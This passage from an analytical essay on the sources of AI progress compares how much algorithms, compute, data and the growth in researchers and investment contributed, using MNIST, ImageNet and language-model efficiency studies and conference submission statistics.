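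Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress may be more important than algorithmic progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group, also credited the result mainly to computing power in a later history, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

But the experiment also relied on a fairly recent idea, elastic distortions, which Patrice Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003. These imitate small uncontrolled movements of the hand. Before each pass, the program applied them to every training image and also rotated, stretched or slanted it. The network rarely trained on the same image twice, which made it hard to memorise the training set even with 12 million weights.

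A year later, the group measured the effect of the distortions on small networks with one hidden layer of 800 units (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*). Seven of these networks had an average error of 1.80% without distortions and 0.69% with them. The largest network of 2010 reduced error further, to 0.35%. In this order, the distortions removed 1.11 percentage points and the larger network 0.34. The reverse order might give a very different split, because the group found that large networks needed the distortions to avoid overfitting.

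Convolution was another way to get the same result. The table combines these results with those from Simard's team and from the group's later convolutional network. The four networks also differ in other details.

| Test error on MNIST | 2003, without a GPU | 2010–11, with a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.70% | 0.35% |
| Convolutional network | 0.40% | 0.35% |

On MNIST, either convolution or a GPU was enough to remove nearly all the removable error, and combining them brought no further gain. Many of the 35 digits that the best plain network got wrong are ambiguous even to a person, so there was little room for the combination to improve on either one alone. Photographs left more room for improvement, and the group's 2011 records on them used both convolution and GPUs.

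### The two experiments compared

The compute figures below are rough estimates based on the number of weights, connections and examples. The starting error for the GPU experiment is the error of Simard's plain network from 2003.

| | Later techniques on a 1989 network | Plain networks on a 2010 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | Basic design, size and training digits | Plain layers and ordinary backpropagation |
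| Changed | Error measure, optimiser, shifted images, dropout, rectified units | Hardware and network size |
| Weights | 9,760 | 1.3 to 12.1 million |
| Training compute | 6 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP | More than 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Test error | 4.09% to 1.59% | 0.70% to 0.35% |
| Relative error reduction | 61% | 50% |
| Also needed | 3.5 times as many passes | Distorted images |

The rerun of the 1989 network suggests that ideas mattered, since a network of the same size could have made far fewer mistakes. The GPU experiment suggests that backpropagation had a poor reputation largely because computers were slow. We cannot compare the 61% with the 50% to decide whether ideas or hardware mattered more, because the training sets, image sizes and starting points all differ.

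Digits are also an easy task, so a technique that is unnecessary for them may still be essential for photographs. The 1989 network already read 95% of digits correctly, far better than the best ImageNet entry's score in 2010.

Karpathy also had 33 years of hindsight. He tried techniques he already knew to be good, so his result leaves out the effort of finding them. Faster hardware had made much of that search possible. A hundred training runs of the original network would take two and a half hours on his laptop but would have taken ten months on the 1989 workstation.

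Researchers in other fields have made cleaner comparisons. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study in which Thorsten Koch and colleagues tested programs for optimisation problems such as scheduling, running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Over about 20 years, hardware had become about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms gave a further speedup of about nine times for linear problems and about 50 times for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. But even this design gives a single answer only if the new programs' advantage does not depend on problem size.

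### Why the shares do not add up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's capability as a straight line against the logarithm of its training compute, F:

capability = k · log F + b

A technique that raises b brings the same gain at any amount of compute. One that raises the slope k brings a larger gain as compute grows. Suppose that new techniques change b by Δb and k by Δk, while compute rises from F₀ to F₁. The total gain in capability is then

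(Δb + Δk · log F₀) + k · log(F₁/F₀) + Δk · log(F₁/F₀)

The part in brackets is the gain from new ideas at the old scale, which the rerun of the 1989 network comes close to measuring. The middle term is the gain from more compute with old ideas, as in the GPU experiment. The last term is an extra gain that appears only when both change, so neither experiment can detect it. It can't be divided between ideas and hardware in any natural way. The shares add up only if new techniques leave the slope unchanged.

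The part in brackets can even be negative. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to ordinary algorithms. On a problem of size N, a program that takes 1,000 · N steps is slower than one that takes N² steps when N is below 1,000, and faster when N is above it. They suggest that some new designs are adaptations to larger computers in this sense, and cite the failed small vision transformer as a possible example.

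### Evidence from language models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolate that the gap would be about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

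Most other improvements helped about equally at every scale the team tested. When the team stripped a modern Transformer of four changes made since 2017, including its normalisation and nonlinearity, performance improved with compute at almost the same rate as before. The improvements also overlapped, so all of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7.

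Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion by sorting techniques into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. In tests on two sizes of a small language model, the compute-independent techniques together reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse and matched the baseline in the larger one. These results fit the researchers' theory, but the researchers did not observe the large gains it predicts at greater scale.

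The exact figures are uncertain. The largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their estimates for large systems depend on extending fitted curves a long way. They also concede that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Sanderson and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as compute-dependent, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. Still, it is fairly clear that the value of some important ideas depends on scale. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of the economic effects of AI automation, points out that effective compute cannot capture this because it reduces all algorithmic progress to one number.

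Scale also affects which ideas researchers keep. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a technique may appear to help only a little, or even do harm, in small experiments and still be valuable in large ones. Someone who had invented the vision transformer in 1989 and tried it on a workstation would probably have seen it do worse than LeCun's network, and would have had good reason to drop it.

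## How much of ImageNet progress came from algorithms, compute and data

After 2012, many research groups trained networks on the same ImageNet photographs and published enough detail for others to work out the training compute. These results provide much more evidence than the experiments on digits. Researchers have used them to estimate how fast algorithms improved and to divide the gains in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. The two main studies start from AlexNet, so neither measures the change of method in 2012.

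### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the compute that later networks needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy. This was the result of their own rerun of AlexNet (the original contest entry had reached 83.6%). They retrained most of the later designs from public code and counted the training operations each one used to reach the target.

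By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Under Moore's law, hardware would have become about 11 times as efficient over the same seven years. The table lists the networks that held the efficiency record.

| Network | Fewer passes, by a factor of | Less compute per pass, by a factor of | Total saving |
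|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, second version, 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet, 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, used 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed only one-eleventh as many passes to train. Most later networks used less compute per pass than AlexNet and also needed fewer passes.

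Most of the apparent slowdown in the table comes from how long AlexNet's team trained the network. Efficiency doubled about every 11 months from 2012 to 2014 and about every 18 months from 2014 to 2019. But the last 28 of AlexNet's 90 training passes raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.1%. If training had stopped after 62 passes, the total efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 15 months in the early period.

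Other training details matter as much. Hernandez and Brown found that many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the program cut the step size tenfold. Reducing the step size gradually instead often made a network look two to four times as efficient, with little effect on its final accuracy.

They credit the 44-fold saving mainly to sparser connections, batch normalisation, residual connections, automated searches for good designs, and networks of a suitable size. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, to suit the easier target alone made it 2.1 times as efficient.

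Machine translation improved faster. The Transformer of 2017 needed 61 times less compute than the 2014 encoder-decoder to reach the same score, and 9 times less than Google's 2016 system. The compute required halved about every six months in the first comparison and every four months in the second. A reset would produce rapid gains like these soon after a change of method, but two comparisons that end with the same unusually good design are weak evidence for a general rate.

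The 44-fold figure also leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible. Including it would require an estimate of how much compute a system with hand-designed features would have needed to match AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown did not attempt. They do argue that the first system to achieve something new might represent a 100-fold gain or more. If they are right, the largest gain in efficiency came just before their data begin.

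"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplies a 25-fold algorithmic gain by OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in training compute to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Others have since lowered the compute estimates behind OpenAI's figure. With Epoch AI's later estimates, in which Google's translation system used the most training compute of any system before 2018, the growth in effective compute would be closer to 350,000-fold.

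### A model of accuracy, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu used the accuracy and compute that researchers reported for their own networks, without retraining them. They added to an existing dataset of 124 image-recognition models. They took at most three models from each paper and excluded re-implementations and networks found by automated search. The exclusion of networks found by automated search would rule out EfficientNet, the source of the 44-fold figure.

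Their model predicts top-1 accuracy:

accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. Because the model multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy down. With t as the number of years since 2012, the fitted equations are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · t + 0.154 · ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

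D = 1.783 + 0.019 · t + 0.063 · ln(images / AlexNet's images)

The terms with t represent algorithmic progress, since they raise accuracy over time even if compute and data stay fixed. We set 0.159 · t equal to 0.154 · ln 2 to find how long algorithms take to match the effect of doubling compute. This gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and report an average of nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within that range.

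The estimated gain from using data more efficiently is small and uncertain, at 38% a year with a range from −47% to 134%, which includes no progress. A single yearly rate for the whole field can also miss some later designs that clearly saved data. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines convolution with attention and reached 88.56% accuracy. The large vision transformer ViT-H/14 had scored 88.55% with 23 times as many training images.

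### Dividing a gain by the Shapley method

One way to attribute a gain to its causes is to change the inputs one at a time and record the improvement at each step. The result depends on the order, because improvements get smaller as accuracy rises, so whichever input changes first gets more credit. The Shapley method, from game theory, averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

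Suppose we start with AlexNet, add three years of algorithmic progress, and use 20 times as much compute on the same number of images. The fitted equations predict the following accuracies.

| | AlexNet's compute | 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 2012 | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| Algorithms of 2015 | 68.8% | 74.3% |

Algorithms add 8.1 percentage points if they improve before compute grows, and 6.4 if they improve after. The average is 7.2 points, or 53% of the total gain of 13.7. Compute adds 7.3 points if it grows first and 5.6 if it grows second, for an average of 6.5 points, or 47%.

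The split is nearly even because, in this model, three years of better algorithms affect C as much as a 22-fold increase in compute, and we assumed a 20-fold increase. The gains from making each change alone add up to 15.4 points, 1.7 more than the gain from making both. The Shapley method divides this overlap equally between algorithms and compute, which is only a convention.

### The shares for well-known networks

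Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to pairs of real networks. In the table, ResNeXt-101 is a later residual network, BiT-L is another large network and the ViT models are vision transformers.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
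| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of ImageNet progress over the whole period to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The shares barely change when Erdil and Besiroglu measure gains in log odds instead of percentage points.

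Algorithms account for 65% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 25% to 35% of the gains from the two residual networks to later systems. The model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, applying the same coefficient of 0.159 to every year, so their share falls whenever compute and data grow faster. We would also expect their share to fall if deep learning had opened up a supply of easy ideas that then ran low, but we can't infer from this decline that it happened.

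At the fitted rate, the eight years of algorithmic progress from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 are worth about a 3,900-fold increase in compute. *GATE* puts ViT-H/14's training compute at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 8,500 times AlexNet's. These two factors are close on a log scale, so algorithms and compute get equal shares. By the same arithmetic, a 65% share for algorithms up to ResNet-50 means that compute grew well under tenfold between AlexNet and ResNet-50. Algorithms have a high share in the early years because researchers were not yet using much more compute.

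Erdil and Besiroglu considered estimating a separate rate for each year, but they had too few models, most of them from later years. They say that their conclusions do not imply a constant pace and that their data cannot reliably answer questions about changes in pace. The table therefore shows a change in the mix of inputs, but it is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed.

The table in their paper gives an error reduction of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the rows for BiT-L imply only 13.8. The larger number is probably a mistake, because the worked example covers a similar period and gave 13.7. The shares themselves look plausible.

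### Thresholds, small samples and selection

A rate measured at one level of accuracy may not hold at another. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 6.7 months for 80% accuracy, 5.4 for 84% and only 0.7 for 88%. The last figure is so low because, in their model, σ(D) is 0.856 with AlexNet's data and the methods of 2012, which limits accuracy to 85.6% regardless of compute. As the target approaches or passes this ceiling, the old methods need an enormous or infinite amount of compute, so any improvement looks very large.

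The simplest explanation for the difference between the two estimates is that both are imprecise. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate partly because they chose an easy target. This can't explain much of the difference, because Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate for a target near AlexNet's accuracy is still below eight months. They also argue that retraining old networks with modern software hides some progress, but faster software mostly shortens the running time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations.

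The small sample makes the model hard to fit. Several very different sets of coefficients match the data about equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resamples the program switched to one of the alternatives. To keep the estimates realistic, Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions that pull most of the coefficients towards zero. Their data included no models from before 2012, so they could not test whether algorithms had improved more slowly in the years of visual words and Fisher vectors.

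Laboratories also choose how much compute and data to use, which can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. Whitfill (2025) explains the problem for language models in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A statistical model with one rate of progress treats all systems from the same year as equally well designed. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, researchers using such a model will attribute some of the gains from methods to data, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less, researchers will overestimate it.

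Whitfill simulated both cases using real dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. He cautions against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ. But he says the problem affects almost all attempts to infer algorithmic progress from published systems, including Erdil and Besiroglu's. Retraining the networks, as Hernandez and Brown did, avoids most of it.

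This uncertainty also affects the returns to research, r, because r is a ratio whose numerator is the rate of algorithmic progress. With a halving time of four months, r would be about six times as high as with a halving time of 25 months.

### Gains that grow with compute

Both studies describe algorithmic progress with one rate, as if a new technique saved the same fraction of compute in a small network as in a large one. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers did not work that way. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the error that training can remove fell as a power of compute:

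removable error = a · compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Let f be the factor by which the Transformer reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM trained with compute C. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. If both methods had the same exponent, f would be constant.

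Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute scale of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between network size and training data account for 88% of this gain on a log scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Much of the apparent progress from a steady flow of inventions could thus have come from a few techniques whose benefit grew as developers used more compute.

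These large-scale figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that they require extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to published systems and found instead that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. Epoch AI suggests better training data as another explanation for rapid measured progress, and thinks both explanations matter.

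If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. The 63% rate can continue without any new inventions as long as compute keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this scale dependence, in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to use them.

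### What this would change for images

If each year's new techniques in image recognition also helped large networks more than small ones, the equation for C would need an extra term that multiplies time by the logarithm of compute. The nine-month halving time would be an average over networks of different sizes, which would overstate algorithmic progress for a small laboratory and understate it for a large company. Some of the 45% credited to algorithms would depend on the growth of compute, and the Shapley method would split the joint gain between the two.

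There is only weak evidence that the gain from replacing convolutional networks with vision transformers depended on scale, though this is the most obvious parallel to the language result. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that it needed two to four times less compute than residual networks, a fairly old convolutional design, to reach the same performance. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a modernised convolutional network matched or outperformed a transformer of similar size, even after training on a large dataset.

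In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this with far more compute. They trained NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021, on about four billion labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The largest reached 90.3% accuracy after roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. A vision transformer had reached 90.2%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that training it on the same chips would take 120,000 core-hours. The comparison uses published results for the transformers, and the NFNets were tuned for those chips, but a gap close to the size of the one between LSTMs and Transformers would still have been hard to miss.

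Residual connections are a better example of a scale-dependent gain in image recognition, because they help deep networks far more than shallow ones. Sanderson and colleagues point out that researchers may discover such techniques in small experiments even when most of the benefit comes at large scale. The adoption of neural networks in 2012 may be another case, since methods built on hand-designed features could benefit less from extra compute. Deep learning's advantage over Fisher vectors could have kept growing for years after AlexNet, even without further ideas.

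Further ideas clearly mattered, however, because the savings found by Hernandez and Brown are real at small scale. EfficientNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, 44 times less compute than AlexNet used, or 30 times less if the comparison uses the shorter AlexNet run. Growing compute cannot explain that saving. At about the same scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only 20-fold for language models over a longer period. The compute needed to match ResNet-50's higher accuracy fell tenfold from 2015 to 2019, about as much as the compute needed to match AlexNet fell from 2014 to 2019. If progress in image recognition had depended mainly on a few techniques whose benefits grow with scale, the saving at the higher accuracy should have been clearly larger.

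## The growth of researchers and investment after 2012

Dividing progress among algorithms, compute and data does not show how much work went into the algorithms. If many researchers joined the field before results improved, a larger workforce could explain the faster progress without a reset. The best yearly records of the field's growth come from NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, and CVPR, the leading computer vision conference.

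### Submissions, attendance and money

Submissions are a better measure than published papers because they include rejected work and so aren't limited by the size of the conference programme. The NeurIPS submission counts up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, and the attendance figures and the 2025 submission count come from NeurIPS (2025). MyHuiban's *Conference Information* lists CVPR submissions except for 2010 to 2013, and CVPR (2026) gives the latest figure. The investment figures cover private funding, acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. They come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an AI institute at Stanford University.

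| Year | NeurIPS submissions | NeurIPS attendance | CVPR submissions | Corporate AI investment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 822 | | 1,160 | |
| 2006 | 833 | | 1,131 | |
| 2007 | 973 | | 1,250 | |
| 2008 | 1,022 | | 1,593 | |
| 2009 | 1,105 | | 1,464 | |
| 2010 | 1,219 | 1,354 | | |
| 2011 | 1,400 | 1,452 | | |
| 2012 | 1,397 | 1,676 | | |
| 2013 | 1,420 | 1,994 | | 14.6 |
| 2014 | 1,678 | 2,581 | 1,807 | 19.0 |
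| 2015 | 1,838 | 3,852 | 2,123 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 2,425 | 5,231 | 2,145 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 8,008 | 2,620 | 53.7 |
| 2018 | 4,856 | 8,648 | 3,303 | 79.6 |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 13,000 | 5,160 | 103.3 |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 22,823 | 6,656 | 221.9 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 17,091 | 7,015 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 15,390 | 8,161 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 16,382 | 9,155 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 19,756 | 11,532 | 253.0 |
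| 2025 | 21,575 | 26,382 | 13,008 | 581.7 |
| 2026 | | | 16,092 | |

The CVPR counts are slightly uncertain, since Paper Copilot's *CVPR statistics* lists 6,424 submissions for 2020, 3% fewer than MyHuiban. NeurIPS met online in 2020 and 2021, which made attending much easier, so the growth rates below use attendance in 2019 and 2025.

| Average growth per year | Before 2012 | 2012–2016 | 2016–2020 | 2020 to latest |
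|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS submissions | 8% (from 2005) | 15% | 41% | 18% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 11% (from 2010) | 33% | 35% (to 2019) | 13% (from 2019) |
| CVPR submissions | 6% (2005–2009) | 9% (2014–2016) | 33% | 16% |
| Corporate AI investment | | 32% (from 2013) | 60% | 21% |

The surge in papers came several years after AlexNet's 2012 debut. NeurIPS received almost the same number of submissions in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and growth peaked at 50% in 2018. At CVPR, where AlexNet should have had the most immediate effect, submissions grew by only 4% a year from 2009 to 2014 and by 1% in 2016.

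Attendance at NeurIPS grew faster than submissions at first, rising by 54% from 2012 to 2014 while submissions rose by 20%. People can attend a conference within months of becoming interested in a subject, but a student who started a doctorate because of AlexNet would have needed a few years to produce much research.

### Broad and narrow counts

The measured growth of research effort depends heavily on how broadly one defines the field. Stanford HAI, which uses a program to classify computer science papers by topic, counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of about 9% a year. NeurIPS submissions grew by 24% a year over the same period. By 2024 there were 2.5 times as many AI publications as in 2013, but 11 times as many NeurIPS submissions.

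Neither measure is clearly right. The broad count includes many papers on subjects that contributed little to image recognition, such as logic and evolutionary computation. The narrow count partly reflects the growing prestige of one conference, which attracts papers that would once have gone elsewhere.

Counts of preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review, are an even less reliable measure of growth in research. Dean reports 32 times as many machine learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009, but NeurIPS submissions rose only 4.4-fold over those years. Much of the difference probably comes from researchers posting papers that they would previously have published only at a conference or in a journal.

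Investment is a poor measure of research effort too. Money spent on buying a company goes to its shareholders and need not fund new research, and much of the money companies raise goes into sales or data centres. Total investment also moves with financial markets. It fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, while NeurIPS submissions rose by 35%. Private investment alone reached $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5% in a year, but nearly half of that went to companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The small teams that made the first breakthroughs had budgets far below these sums.

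### New entrants and researchers who changed method

The number of deep learning papers can rise because the field grows or because its existing members change method:

deep learning papers = all papers · share using deep learning

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the second factor using abstracts from the artificial intelligence section of the preprint server arXiv. Through the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks competed steadily with support vector machines, Bayesian networks, Markov methods and evolutionary algorithms. After 2012, neural networks took a growing lead over all of them. Hao cautions that these abstracts cover only a fraction of the field's work. The section also excludes many papers on vision and language, which have their own sections.

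Total submissions grew so slowly that most of the early increase in deep learning papers must have come from researchers who switched methods. As an invented example, suppose deep learning's share of NeurIPS submissions tripled from 10% to 30% between 2012 and 2014. Since total submissions rose by 20%, the number of deep learning papers would have risen 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, growth in total submissions would account for only 14% of that increase, and the switch in methods for 86%. Any large rise in deep learning's share would give a similar result.

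Ross Girshick switched to deep learning after working with Felzenszwalb on the deformable part model. He then led the work on R-CNN, which replaced that model. Researchers like him brought knowledge that newcomers lacked. Such switches do not affect a headcount of all vision researchers, although they changed what the field worked on.

Growth from researchers switching to deep learning must end as its share of papers approaches 100%. NeurIPS submissions nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, so even if deep learning's share had doubled, about two-thirds of the growth in deep learning papers, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have come from the increase in total submissions. By then the field was recruiting many new researchers or its members were each writing more papers, and probably both.

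Recent evidence suggests that new people are entering the field. CVPR's 2025 submissions had more than 40,000 different authors, according to CVPR's *Three of the Hottest Topics in Computer Vision Today* (2025), and Phillip Isola, a programme chair, attributes the growth to students taking degrees in AI. NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The chairs warn that recruiting so many makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle papers and that decisions will be noisier. This effect of rapid growth is one reason why λ may be below 1.

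### The hiring wave and industry's share

Companies began competing for deep learning researchers soon after AlexNet. In March 2013 Google bought a company that Hinton had founded with his AlexNet co-authors, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The reported price was $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person. Facebook announced an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun in December 2013. Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports.

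Such prices suggest that experts were scarce and that companies expected deep learning to be valuable. Hinton, LeCun and DeepMind's staff were already working on neural networks, so the purchases did not themselves add researchers. They mainly gave these people more computing power and colleagues. Sutskever published his encoder-decoder for translation at Google in September 2014, eighteen months after Google bought Hinton's company, and each of its networks was trained on four times as many GPUs as AlexNet.

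In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 AI systems that Epoch AI classed as notable, and universities produced one. But universities still publish far more research. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to universities and 11.5% to industry. Companies accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, and that number fell to 6 for 2024.

The two shares are not directly comparable, because most university papers do not try to build a leading system. But the shares do indicate that paper counts are a weaker guide to research effort in recent years than around 2012. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable systems of 2025, and much of the research behind those systems presumably never appeared in a paper. If companies publish a falling share of their research, submissions understate the growth of effort at the frontier. Submissions could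 also overstate growth, because students under pressure to publish can divide the same work into more papers.

### Which came first

The first large results in speech recognition, in 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet all came before the hiring wave and the surge in submissions, so neither could have caused them. NeurIPS submissions had been growing since at least 2001, and by this measure the field was about 70% larger in 2011 than in 2005, but growth of 9% a year is no reason to expect a sudden jump in progress. At most, the larger field made it somewhat more likely that someone would try a large network on a GPU, as Olsson's model suggests.

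Research effort, measured by CVPR submissions, also grew too little to explain the faster progress immediately after AlexNet. ImageNet error fell by 9% a year before AlexNet and by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, which is more than five times as fast in logarithmic terms. CVPR submissions rose by only 23% between 2009 and 2014. Even with λ = 1, that growth leaves nearly all of the speed-up unexplained, although the pre-AlexNet baseline is weak.

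The number of teams entering the ImageNet contest is a narrower measure of effort, and it explains more of the faster progress. In 2013 and 2014, the contest attracted three to five times as many teams as the average for its first three years. With λ = 1, this increase comes close to accounting for the faster pace. With λ = 0.5, it would make progress only about twice as fast. Most of these teams were probably existing groups changing subject or method. Because they came after AlexNet, they can help explain why fast progress continued, but not why it began.

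Machine translation best supports the view that people and money mattered. By 2014, attendance at NeurIPS had risen by half and Google had bought two of the leading groups. The interest created by speech and image recognition therefore came before the success in translation and could have helped cause it. But Sutskever's encoder-decoder paper had only three authors, so the larger workforce probably mattered more for the engineering that followed.

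A decade later, growth may again have followed a visible success. NeurIPS submissions grew by only 10% in total from 2020 to 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they grew by 19%, 27% and 38% in successive years, and corporate investment more than doubled in 2025. The pandemic may have caused some of the slowdown before ChatGPT's release.

### Computing capital and labour

Counting people leaves out the computers they use. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how much each contributes by splitting research effort, E^λ, into two terms:

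growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · S^a · C^c

S is the research team's human capital (the number of researchers, adjusted for quality), and C is computing capital. The exponents a and c are the percentages by which progress speeds up when S or C, respectively, rises by 1%.

The data cover 151 vision systems published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on ImageNet or COCO, an object-detection benchmark. The researchers measured progress as a system's improvement over the baselines that other papers used at the time. They expressed this improvement in log odds, so that gains near 0% or 100% accuracy count for more. They used each system's compute for C.

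Human capital was harder to measure because even good junior researchers have few citations. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to predict each paper's later citations and the quality of the journal or conference that published it. Its inputs included the authors' publication records and their institutions' rankings and grants. The network compressed these inputs into one number before making its predictions, and that number served as the measure of human capital, S.

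| | Systems | Exponent for human capital, a | Exponent for computing, c | Computing's implied share of research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 29% to 31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.25 | 41% to 44% |
| Both together | 136 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 34% to 37% |

Human capital mattered more than compute in both tasks. In the combined estimates, doubling human capital made progress about 21% to 23% faster, and doubling compute made it 11% to 13% faster. Doubling both made it 34% to 39% faster, which corresponds to a λ between 0.4 and 0.5.

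The last column of the table, c / (a + c), is the share of its staff and computer budget that an efficient research group would spend on computers. Such a group should get the same progress from the last dollar spent on staff as from the last dollar spent on computers, which happens when spending on each is proportional to its exponent. In most American science and engineering, equipment makes up 3% to 20% of research spending. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that deep learning depends much more on capital than other research does.

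That contrast is probably too strong. It compares what an efficient deep learning group should spend with what university departments in other fields actually spent, and those departments may have had less equipment than they could have used well. The compute figures also cover only the published system, not the experiments that led to it. A larger training run can raise accuracy without any new idea, so c may partly measure the benefit of scale rather than the contribution of computers to research. Errors in measuring human capital would tend to lower a, which would also make computing look more important than it is.

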